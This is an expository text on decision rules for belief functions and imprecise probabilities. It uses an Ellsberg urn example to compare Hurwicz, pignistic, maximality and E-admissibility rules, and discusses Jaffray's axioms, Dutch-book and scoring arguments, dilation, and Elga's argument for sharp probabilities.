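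Hurwicz's rule can also be hard to apply when there are too many possible acts to list. Goerigk and colleagues prove that using it to find the lowest-cost solution to a planning problem with uncertain costs is NP-hard for every β below 1, even when costs are linear and the decision variables continuous. This means that no efficient general method is known. Full pessimism (β = 1) is easier because the highest of several linear costs is a convex function, which standard methods can minimise, whereas the lowest is not convex.

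Smets's pignistic rule, named after the Latin *pignus* (a wager), shares each mass equally among the members of its focal set and then maximises expected utility with the resulting probabilities. In the urn, each colour gets probability 1/3, so both choices are ties. Because the rule uses a single probability distribution, it can never reproduce the usual pair of strict preferences.

The pignistic value of a bet also depends on how finely we describe the answers. If we distinguish pale yellow from deep yellow, the mass of 2/3 splits three ways and black gets only 2/9. The black bet falls to 22.2, below red, while "red or yellow" rises to 77.8, above "black or yellow". Nic Wilson proved that, over all refinements of the frame, the pignistic value of an act ranges between its lower and upper expected utilities. Choosing the frame therefore has the same effect as choosing β, even though the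 rule appears to need no parameter. Smets answered that we must fix a "betting frame" before computing the probabilities, and Denœux remarks that users often overlook this step.

We can also get probabilities by rescaling the contour function so that it sums to 1. An advantage is that the probabilities are the same whether we transform belief functions before or after combining them by Dempster's rule. In the urn, the plausibilities 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 become probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so red gets 0.2 although we know that exactly a third of the balls are red. Denœux knew of no argument for using this transformation to make decisions.

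Ronald Yager extended two more classical rules. The first weights the utilities in a focal set by their rank from best to worst. It includes all four rules in the table as special cases, and for focal sets of two elements it is the same as Hurwicz's rule. The second minimises regret, the difference between what an act pays and what the best available act would have paid. We take the largest regret in each focal set and average these values, using the masses as weights. If only the red and black bets are on offer, red has an expected regret of 66.7 and black 33.3, so black is preferred. If all four bets are on offer, red still has 66.7 but black rises to 100, because other bets now pay on yellow and black does not, so red is preferred to black. The order of two bets can therefore depend on which other bets are available, which violates a condition of most theories of rational choice.

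### Rules that can leave acts unranked

A person who knows little may reasonably have no preference between two acts. Several rules allow this, and each compares acts in its own way:

- **Interval dominance** ranks f above g if the lower value of f is at least the upper value of g.
- **Interval bound dominance** ranks f above g if both ends of f's interval are at least as high as those of g's.
- **Maximality**, due to Peter Walley, ranks f above g if the lower expected utility of the difference f − g is at least 0. Equivalently, f does at least as well as g under every distribution in the credal set.

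None of them ranks red against black, or "red or yellow" against "black or yellow". To see how they differ, compare the black bet with two others: the same bet plus a sure dollar, and a $100 bet on yellow plus a sure dollar. These two bets both have the interval from 1 to 67.7.

| Rule | Black plus $1 against black | Yellow plus $1 against black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval dominance | unranked | unranked |
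| Interval bound dominance | black plus $1 is better | yellow plus $1 is better |
| Maximality | black plus $1 is better | unranked |

Interval dominance is too weak to recommend taking a free dollar, because it compares f under one distribution with g under another, although the urn has only one composition. Interval bound dominance is too strong. It compares only the two intervals and ignores which balls pay, so it ranks a bet on yellow plus one dollar above a bet on black, even though all 60 balls could be black. Maximality gives the sensible answer in both columns. But it depends only on the difference between two gambles, so it must treat Ellsberg's two choices alike, because red minus black and "red or yellow" minus "black or yellow" both pay 100 on red, −100 on black and 0 on yellow. Maximality can therefore permit the usual pattern but can't explain why people prefer it.

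Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty*, defend interval bound dominance as a better balance between conviction and decisiveness. Their argument depends mostly on one axiom. Under it, if we can't compare f with a sure amount x but prefer x to g, and can't compare g with a sure amount y but prefer f to y, then we must prefer f to g. These conditions hold when f is a bet on yellow plus $1, g is a bet on black, x is $67 and y is 50 cents, so the axiom forces us to prefer yellow plus $1. Anyone who finds that preference arbitrary has a reason to reject the axiom.

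One interval lies above another in this sense exactly when Hurwicz's rule gives the same ranking for every β. Denœux therefore thinks comparing intervals this way suits an adviser who accepts Hurwicz's rule but knows nothing about the client's attitude to ambiguity. Bardier and colleagues show that if someone with these partial preferences must still choose, and extends those preferences in a well-behaved way, the result is Hurwicz's rule with a single fixed β.

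E-admissibility, due to Isaac Levi, accepts an act if at least one distribution in the credal set makes it the best of all those available, whereas maximality compares acts in pairs. The two criteria agree when there are two acts, but E-admissibility can be stricter when there are three. Suppose you can bet $100 on black, $100 on yellow or $90 on red. The red bet has an expected value of $30. It beats black if there are few black balls and beats yellow if there are few yellow ones, so maximality keeps all three. But the expected values of black and yellow always add up to about $66.67, so at least one of them is $33.33 or more. Red is therefore never the best of the three, and E-admissibility excludes it.

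The worst-case rule picks this same red bet, because the other two have a worst case of 0. This choice is hard to defend if you can toss a fair coin to decide between black and yellow, which wins $100 with probability 1/3 for any composition of the urn and so has an expected value of $33.3. Teddy Seidenfeld gave a different argument for E-admissibility over the worst-case rule, based on problems that involve a sequence of decisions.

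For n acts, interval dominance needs 2n expectations, maximality needs n² − n, and E-admissibility needs a linear program for each act. Each stricter rule only removes acts from the looser rule's list, so applying the rules in that order saves computation. It is less clear whether maximality and E-admissibility make sense for someone who rejects the credal set. Denœux suggests a reading of maximality that avoids the credal set, in which f is better than g if we expect a person who chose f to do better than one who chose g, even when the ambiguity is resolved in favour of the person who chose g. He leaves open whether E-admissibility has such a reading.

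### Jaffray's axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that three axioms about preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over prizes, imply expected utility:

1. Preferences are complete and transitive, so we can rank any two lotteries and the rankings never form a cycle.
2. Preferences are continuous, so no prize is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it outweighs everything else.
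3. Preferences are independent of common parts. If we prefer P to Q, we also prefer a mixture of P and R to the same mixture of Q and R.

In *Linear utility theory for belief functions* (1989), Jean-Yves Jaffray applied the theory to mass functions over prizes. The red bet becomes a mass of 1/3 on {100} and 2/3 on {0}, and the black bet a mass of 1/3 on {0} and 2/3 on {0, 100}. The three axioms then hold exactly when preferences follow

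U(m) = the sum of m(A) U(A) over all focal sets A,

where U(A) is the value of knowing only that the prize is in A. Ellsberg's usual choices satisfy this formula. If U({0}) = 0 and U({100}) = 100, choosing red over black requires 2/3 × U({0, 100}) < 33.3. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" requires 33.3 + 2/3 × U({0, 100}) < 66.7. Both conditions reduce to U({0, 100}) < 50, so the two choices express one judgement: a prize of $0 or $100 about which we know nothing more is worth less than a fair coin toss for $100.

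Jaffray keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but gives up Savage's sure-thing principle. The independence axiom applies when we mix two mass functions in known proportions. Adding $100 on yellow isn't such a mixture, because it changes {0} to {0, 100} for the red bet and {0, 100} to {100} for the black one.

The formula requires a value for every set of prizes, which is impractical, so Jaffray added a dominance axiom. Under this axiom, a set A is at least as good as a set B if A's worst prize is at least as good as B's worst and A's best is at least as good as B's best. The value of a set then depends only on its worst and best prizes. For each such pair, we can ask which β makes a person indifferent between the set and a lottery that gives the worst prize with probability β and the best with probability 1 − β. Hurwicz's rule is the case where β is the same for every pair.

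This axiom rules out the pignistic rule, under which {0, 90, 100} is worth 63.3 and {0, 100} is worth 50. Jaffray defends the axiom by comparing acts under total ignorance about three states. An act that pays 0, 100 and 100 in the three states is never worse than one that pays 0, 90 and 100, so {0, 100} is at least as good as {0, 90, 100}. But the second act is never worse than one that pays 0, 0 and 100, which also has the prize set {0, 100}, so the two sets are equally good. Someone who still prefers {0, 90, 100} must think that the number of prizes on the list carries information, which is the principle of indifference again. Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz had similarly concluded that, under total ignorance and a few reasonable conditions, only an act's worst and best results should matter.

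Jaffray took independence for mass functions as a basic assumption. Jaffray and Wakker instead started, as Dempster did, from a source with known probabilities and a mapping from its outcomes to sets of answers. They derived Jaffray's criterion from a continuity condition and a weakened sure-thing principle. In support, they argued that people should be indifferent between acts that give the same mass function over prizes.

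### Smets's argument for probabilities

Smets wanted to represent beliefs with belief functions but base decisions on probabilities, because someone who bets at odds that don't form a probability distribution can face a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. To choose the distribution, he relied on linearity. If a coin toss decides which of two mass functions will describe our evidence, the probabilities for the mixture should be the average of the probabilities for the two mass functions. Smets (2005) argues that this requirement is "unavoidable" for anyone who accepts expected utility, since the value of a bet before the toss should be the average of its values after it. Denœux finds the argument complex and thinks it needs re-examination.

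Linearity alone doesn't imply that the mass of each focal set is divided equally among its members, although Denœux's review presents it as if it did. A rule that gives the whole mass to whichever member comes first in the alphabet is also linear. Equal division requires the further assumption that the rule treats all members of a focal set alike, which is the principle of indifference applied within each set. Linearity also doesn't distinguish Smets's approach from Jaffray's, since Jaffray's values are also averages over the masses. They disagree about whether a single probability distribution must determine the values of all bets. Under the worst-case rule, $100 on black and $100 on yellow are each worth 0, while $100 on either is worth 66.7, and no single probability distribution gives all three values.

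### Interval-valued utilities

Jaffray's completeness axiom is demanding under ignorance because it requires a definite exchange rate between an unknown prize and an ordinary lottery. Denœux and Shenoy drop this requirement. In their theory, the reference lottery used to value a set of prizes can put some mass on "either the best prize or the worst". Utilities then become intervals. One act is at least as good as another when both ends of its interval are at least as high as the other's, so some pairs of acts remain unranked.

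For the urn, suppose a person judges {0, 100} to be equivalent to a mass of 0.2 on {100}, 0.6 on {0} and 0.2 on {0, 100}. The value of {0, 100} then runs from 20 to 40, that of the black bet from 13.3 to 26.7, and that of "red or yellow" from 46.7 to 60, so the usual choices follow. If the person can't say anything about {0, 100}, all the mass stays on the pair, and the original intervals remain and give no ranking. If the reference lotteries are ordinary probabilities, the theory coincides with Jaffray's.

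Jaffray's and Smets's axioms don't involve Dempster's rule, so they would apply equally well to a theory that combined evidence in some other way. Denœux hoped for axioms more closely tied to how belief functions combine.

### Goals instead of utilities

All these theories assume that people can attach a utility to each outcome, which Shafer doubts. The utility of a new car depends on whether you will keep your driving licence and stay healthy enough to drive, so any number you give it already reflects probabilities for later events. A finer description of the future might lead to a different number.

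In a paper written in 1982 and published in 2016, Shafer proposed starting from goals, which people set deliberately and can weight by importance. For each goal, the method takes the belief that an act achieves it minus the belief that the act rules it out. The act's score is the weighted sum of these differences. When the beliefs are probabilities, choosing the act with the highest score is the same as maximising expected utility. In the urn example, if winning the $100 is the only goal, betting on red scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and betting on black scores 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The other two bets both score 1/3. With one goal, the method agrees with Hurwicz's rule at β = 1/2. To produce the choices people usually make, it would need a larger penalty for missing information.

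## Arguments that rational belief must be a single probability

We have to choose among decision rules only because a belief function leaves some probabilities open. Many Bayesians think a rational person would never leave them open. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, holds that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and that it can do anything belief functions or fuzzy logic can do, and do it better. Most arguments for this view show that someone whose beliefs don't form a probability distribution does worse than necessary however things turn out.

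### Buying and selling at the same price

In the example of the friend whose house is "about ten minutes" from the station, the evidence gave "near" a belief of 0.36 and a plausibility of 0.60, and "not near" a belief of 0.40 and a plausibility of 0.64. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if the house is near, another pays $100 if it isn't, and someone uses belief as her price for both buying and selling each ticket. An opponent can buy both tickets from her for $36 + $40 = $76 and then collect $100, because one of the two must pay. She is certain to lose $24, which makes this a Dutch book. If she uses plausibility instead, the opponent can sell her both tickets for $124, and she collects $100. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to $100, as prices based on probabilities would.

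Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, objects to the assumption that a person must have one rate for betting both on and against an event. He calls it the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it compelling. Currency and used-car dealers buy for less than they sell for. If Bel sets the highest price we will pay and Pl the lowest price we will accept, we buy the two tickets for at most $36 and $40, and sell them for at least $60 and $64. Buying both or selling both earns us at least $24.

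No combination of trades at these prices can guarantee a loss. At least one probability distribution P lies between Bel and Pl. Under P, every trade has an expected gain of at least 0, so any combination does too and can't lose in every case. The proof requires only that P exist mathematically, so it also applies to people who, like Shafer, deny that P is anybody's true probability.

However, the proof covers only trades made at one time. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show that Dempster conditioning can lead to a guaranteed loss over time. In the three prisoners puzzle, it raises prisoner a's chance of a pardon from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives. Before the answer, he will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if he dies. After it, he will pay $45 for one that pays $100 if he lives. The two tickets cost him $105 and together pay exactly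 $100. The geometric rule, which they also study, keeps only the masses on sets wholly inside what we have learned. It lowers his chance to 0 after either answer, so an opponent can exploit him in the other direction.

Shafer would reply that Dempster's rule doesn't apply to the prisoners. But Walley's defence supports Bel and Pl as prices, not Dempster's rule. Walley prefers a more general theory of lower and upper expectations that includes belief functions as a special case.

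### Betting with pignistic probabilities

Smets would set the prices with his pignistic rule, which divides each mass equally among the members of its set. The masses in the house example were 0.36 on {near}, 0.24 on {near, middling}, 0.12 on {middling} and 0.28 on {middling, far}, so the prices are 0.48 for near, 0.38 for middling and 0.14 for far. Nobody can make a Dutch book against these prices with bets all placed at one time.

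The difficulty comes when we learn something. Suppose the person will soon find out whether the house is far. Bayes' rule would raise "near" to 0.48/0.86, or about 0.56, if it isn't. Dempster conditioning moves the 0.28 to middling and leaves the pignistic probability of "near" at 0.48. An opponent can use this difference:

1. Today, he sells her a ticket for $55 that pays $100 if the house is near and gives a refund if it is far. By her current probabilities she expects to gain 70 cents.
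2. He also pays her 75 cents for a ticket that pays $5 if the house is far, which she values at 70 cents.
3. If the house turns out not to be far, she values the first ticket at $48 and gladly sells it back for $49.

She loses $5.25 if the house isn't far and $4.25 if it is. She could avoid this by computing the pignistic probabilities once and using Bayes' rule from then on, but then the belief function would play no part after the first bet. She could also foresee her later price and refuse the first ticket. That is sensible, but then her current probabilities don't determine which bets she should take today, which was their purpose.

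### Penalties for wrong beliefs

Lindley (1981), in *Reply to Shafer*, gives an argument that doesn't involve an opponent. It uses Bruno de Finetti's proposal that a person who states a degree of belief a for an event should receive a penalty of (1 − a)² if the event happens and a² if it doesn't. The table applies this penalty to the two beliefs about the house, and to the two probabilities obtained by adding 0.12 to each belief.

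| Degrees for "near" and "not near" | Total penalty if near | Total penalty if not near |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36 and 0.40 | 0.570 | 0.490 |
| 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.541 | 0.461 |

The probabilities have the lower penalty in both cases, so stating the beliefs looks like a mistake. Lindley extended the argument to a wide class of penalties. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, restate his theorem: if we add up the penalties for different events, and no other degrees of belief have a lower total penalty in every case, then the degrees must be a fixed transformation of a probability. Lindley concluded that belief functions, possibility measures and even the confidence levels of ordinary statistics all fail this test. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, generalises the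 argument to several non-classical logics, where a transformation of the degrees must again be a probability.

Goodman and colleagues reply that some belief functions pass this test. Suppose two answers are drawn independently from a probability distribution Q, and the focal set consists of whatever was drawn. Then Bel(A) = Q(A)², the probability that both answers fall in A. If Q gives "near" 0.6, the beliefs in "near" and "not near" are 0.36 and 0.16, and under some penalties no other beliefs can beat them. But these beliefs contain the same information as Q, since Q(A) is the square root of Bel(A).

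Goodman and colleagues also prove that a belief function fails if it gives two events the same belief but gives their negations different beliefs. The road sensor's belief function fails because it gives "pedestrian" and "other" belief 0, but gives "not pedestrian" belief 0 and "not other" belief 0.9. Goodman and colleagues add that possibility measures are limits of measures that pass, but their proof assumes that every degree is below 1, whereas possibility theory requires some answer to have degree 1.

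Their other reply is that Lindley's theorem depends on adding the penalties. Under some other ways of combining them, the unbeatable degrees of belief need not be transformations of a probability. But addition is the natural choice if the penalties are sums of money, so this reply needs a reason for combining them differently.

A more basic reply is that the penalty scores Bel as a guess at whether the event is true and leaves out Pl. If the rules require one number per event, the person with these beliefs can state her pignistic probabilities, 0.48 and 0.52.

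Lindley then asks what the other numbers mean, and in particular how we can understand the rate at which Shafer discounts a source except through behaviour. Walley answers this question directly with buying and selling prices. Shafer acknowledged that his theory's lack of a behavioural interpretation troubled several critics, most of whom were themselves dissatisfied with Bayesian theory. He explains the numbers by comparing evidence to coded messages whose chances we know. This comparison doesn't require any bets, but it also gives no way to detect when someone uses the numbers badly.

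### A probability over probabilities

Lindley also denies that a single probability hides how much we know. Suppose an urn holds many balls, each red or black. In one case we know that half are red. In the other, the proportion p of red balls is unknown, and we describe it by a probability distribution with mean 1/2. If we draw one ball and win a prize when it is red, the probability of winning is 1/2 in both cases, and Lindley thinks that the strength of our knowledge is irrelevant. He considers people who prefer the known urn, as in Ellsberg's experiment, incoherent.

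The difference matters if we draw two balls and win when they have the same colour. For a given p, we win with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p has mean 1/2 and variance σ², averaging over p gives 1/2 + 2σ². A second-order probability, meaning a probability distribution over probabilities, can therefore distinguish knowledge from ignorance.

| What we assume about p | Red on one draw | Same colour on two draws |
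| --- | --- | --- |
| exactly 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1 |
| nothing: a mass of 1 on the whole range from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 |

The table also supports a reply. Each of the middle rows assumes a definite opinion about how the urn was filled, and they give different answers. Someone who knows nothing about the urn has no reason to choose either, so they would have to apply the principle of indifference again, this time to the opinions, and would face the same problems. The last row avoids this choice but gives an interval instead of a single probability.

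Shafer (1982), in *Lindley's Paradox*, makes a similar objection with a burglary example. Police find glass on a suspect's clothes and compare its refractive index with that of the broken window. Suppose the two differ by 2.5 standard errors, so that a significance test would reject a match at about the 1% level. Suppose also that a match has a prior probability of 1/2, and that the other half is spread over possible indices in a normal distribution centred on the window's value. The posterior probability of a match is then 0.31 if this distribution has a standard deviation of 10 standard errors, 0.81 if it is 100, and 0.98 if it is 1,000.

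A wider distribution is meant to express less knowledge about other glass, but it makes the match nearly certain because it gives a very low probability to any particular index near the window's. According to Shafer, the Bayesian analysis seems to treat a diffuse prior as strong evidence.

Lindley answers that comparing two small probabilities is normal, since most things that happen to us are improbable. He would base the distribution on measurements of real window glass, which is a good answer when such records exist. When they don't, the width we choose for the distribution determines the conclusion. A second-order probability can represent any particular state of partial knowledge, but we still need a reason for the shape of the distribution.

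### When learning widens the interval

The next argument is that even if probability intervals are acceptable, updating them causes problems. In Andrew Gelman's example, a boxer is about to fight a wrestler, and we know nothing about who will win. Someone tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events will tell us whether they "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Gong and Meng compare the results of different updating rules in this example.

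| | Before | After "match" | After "no match" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, credal conditioning | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Heads, Dempster conditioning | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Boxer wins, credal conditioning | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Boxer wins, Dempster conditioning | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Once we know that the events match, "heads" and "the boxer won" must have the same probability, because they are true or false together. Credal conditioning makes the coin as uncertain as the fight, whereas Dempster conditioning gives the fight the coin's precise probability. Gong and Meng find the second result no less unsettling, because we gain precise knowledge about the fight whatever the witness says.

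Dilation is the widening of an interval after every possible observation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out when it occurs. It can't happen with a single probability distribution, because the present probability is an average of the possible later ones. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

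Suppose a bet on the coin wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails, so it is worth $1 now. After either report from the witness, someone who conditions the credal set and judges acts by their worst case would value the bet at −$10 and refuse it. She would therefore pay up to $1 not to hear the witness.

The widening itself is easier to defend. If the boxer wins with probability π, independently of the coin, the probability of heads becomes π after "match" and 1 − π after "no match", and the average is 1/2. We update each such distribution in the credal set on the report in the normal way. The interval widens because we don't know whether π is high or low, so we don't know whether the report should raise or lower the probability of heads. Listing the two intervals separately hides that a high value in one goes with a low value in the other.

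This explains the interval but not the $1 payment. She could decide in advance to take the bet whatever the witness says, a policy worth exactly $1 under every distribution in the set. But after the report, she would abandon the policy if she followed her worst-case rule.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that no sensible rule for making choices fits interval-valued beliefs. He imagines an agent who cares only about money. She knows that she will be offered two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow, one right after the other, and that her opinion of H won't change in between. Suppose her probability for H is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8.

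| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting both bets guarantees $5, so Elga claims that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both. An agent with a single probability p accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so she always accepts at least one. If she has the interval instead, each bet has a positive expected value for some probabilities in it and a negative one for others. Maximality and E-admissibility, applied to one bet at a time, therefore allow her to refuse both.

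Some theorists accept this result. Isaac Levi sees no obligation to use the same distribution for both choices. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. He then considers rules that would prevent the double refusal.

One option is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, here 0.45. Elga replies that if the evidence is too thin to fix a probability, it would be odd if it fixed the value of a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. When there are only two possible answers, Smets's rule also gives the midpoint, so the objection applies to him too. Smets could say that the belief function still matters for combining later evidence. With more than two answers the rules can differ, because midpoints need not add up to 1. For the road sensor, the midpoints are 0.5 for a pedestrian, 0.5 for a vehicle and 0.05 for anything else, which add up to 1.05.

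Another proposal is that refusing A narrows the agent's interval to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that she then accepts B. But choosing a coat would then change her opinion about the weather, even though she has learned nothing about it. A third proposal is that she should make a plan when she refuses A and stick to it. Elga objects that once she has refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences as it would if nobody had ever offered A. If she cares only about money, breaking her plan costs her nothing, so she can't be rationally required to accept B in one case and free to refuse it in the other.

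Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument fails against one rule, that of judging acts by their lowest expected value. An agent who follows this rule and predicts her own later choices reasons backwards. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because $5 for certain is better than A's lowest expected value of −$5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end up with nothing. She therefore accepts A and then B. Elga credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with explaining this, and Seidenfeld with making closely related points earlier. He adds that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the bet on the coin.

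The same reasoning protects Hurwicz's rule and any other rule that ranks every act and values a certain $5 above nothing. Elga's argument is therefore a problem mainly for rules that leave acts unranked. In defense of these rules, *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* replies that Elga has not shown that only single probabilities satisfy his principle, and that we should resist the principle anyway. An agent who chooses among all four rows of the table at the start would never choose "neither", because "both" pays more in every case. The disagreement is about whether an agent who chooses one step at a time has any reason to keep to that choice.

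### What a membership degree measures

Another objection to random fuzzy sets is that their degrees of membership are hard to interpret. We can interpret the probability that a sensor is faulty as a frequency or a betting rate, but it's less clear what it means for 1.75 to be "close to 1.5" to degree 0.5. Researchers have no agreed way to measure such degrees. Walley regards a clear interpretation as the most basic requirement for any measure of uncertainty, because without one we can't justify the rules for calculating with it. He finds the rules of fuzzy logic quite arbitrary for this reason.

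One answer treats the degree as a likelihood. Suppose we show parcels to 100 speakers and ask whether they would call each one "mid-sized", and 30 say yes for a small parcel, 60 for a medium one, 48 for a large one and 18 for an extra-large one. Dividing by 60, the largest count, gives degrees of 0.5, 1, 0.8 and 0.3, the numbers in the earlier example of two colleagues and one parcel. If the colleagues choose their words independently given the parcel's size, their likelihoods multiply, as in the generalised product-intersection rule.

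This answer concedes something to Lindley, since it derives the degrees from ordinary probabilities, and only the missing prior separates the method from his. It also has two practical limits:

- The degrees depend on which words the speakers can choose from. Fewer people would say "mid-sized" if they could also say "medium".
- Dividing by the highest value discards information when there are several interpretations. Suppose the friend would say "about ten minutes" of half the walks that fit the phrase perfectly, but of only a tenth of such drives. Hearing the phrase then makes walking more likely. The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two interpretations must already allow for this, because the fuzzy sets no longer can.

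The other answer treats possibility as an upper probability. An event's possibility is the lowest price at which we would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs, and its necessity is the highest price at which we would buy one. We can measure the fuzzy set "close to 1.5" by asking for prices on nested intervals. Someone with the triangular fuzzy set described earlier would pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if X lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and up to $50 if the interval is 1.25 to 1.75. Many experts already give ranges with stated levels of confidence, so this is probably the easier way to measure it.

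But by Denœux's criterion, such ranges call for Dempster's rule, as the nested circles of a GPS specification did. Interpreting the degrees as upper probabilities thus gives them a clear meaning but doesn't justify multiplying them, whereas interpreting them as likelihoods justifies the multiplication. An analyst should ask experts how they use words if the product rule will be applied, or how they would bet if Dempster's rule will be, and the two questions may produce different curves.
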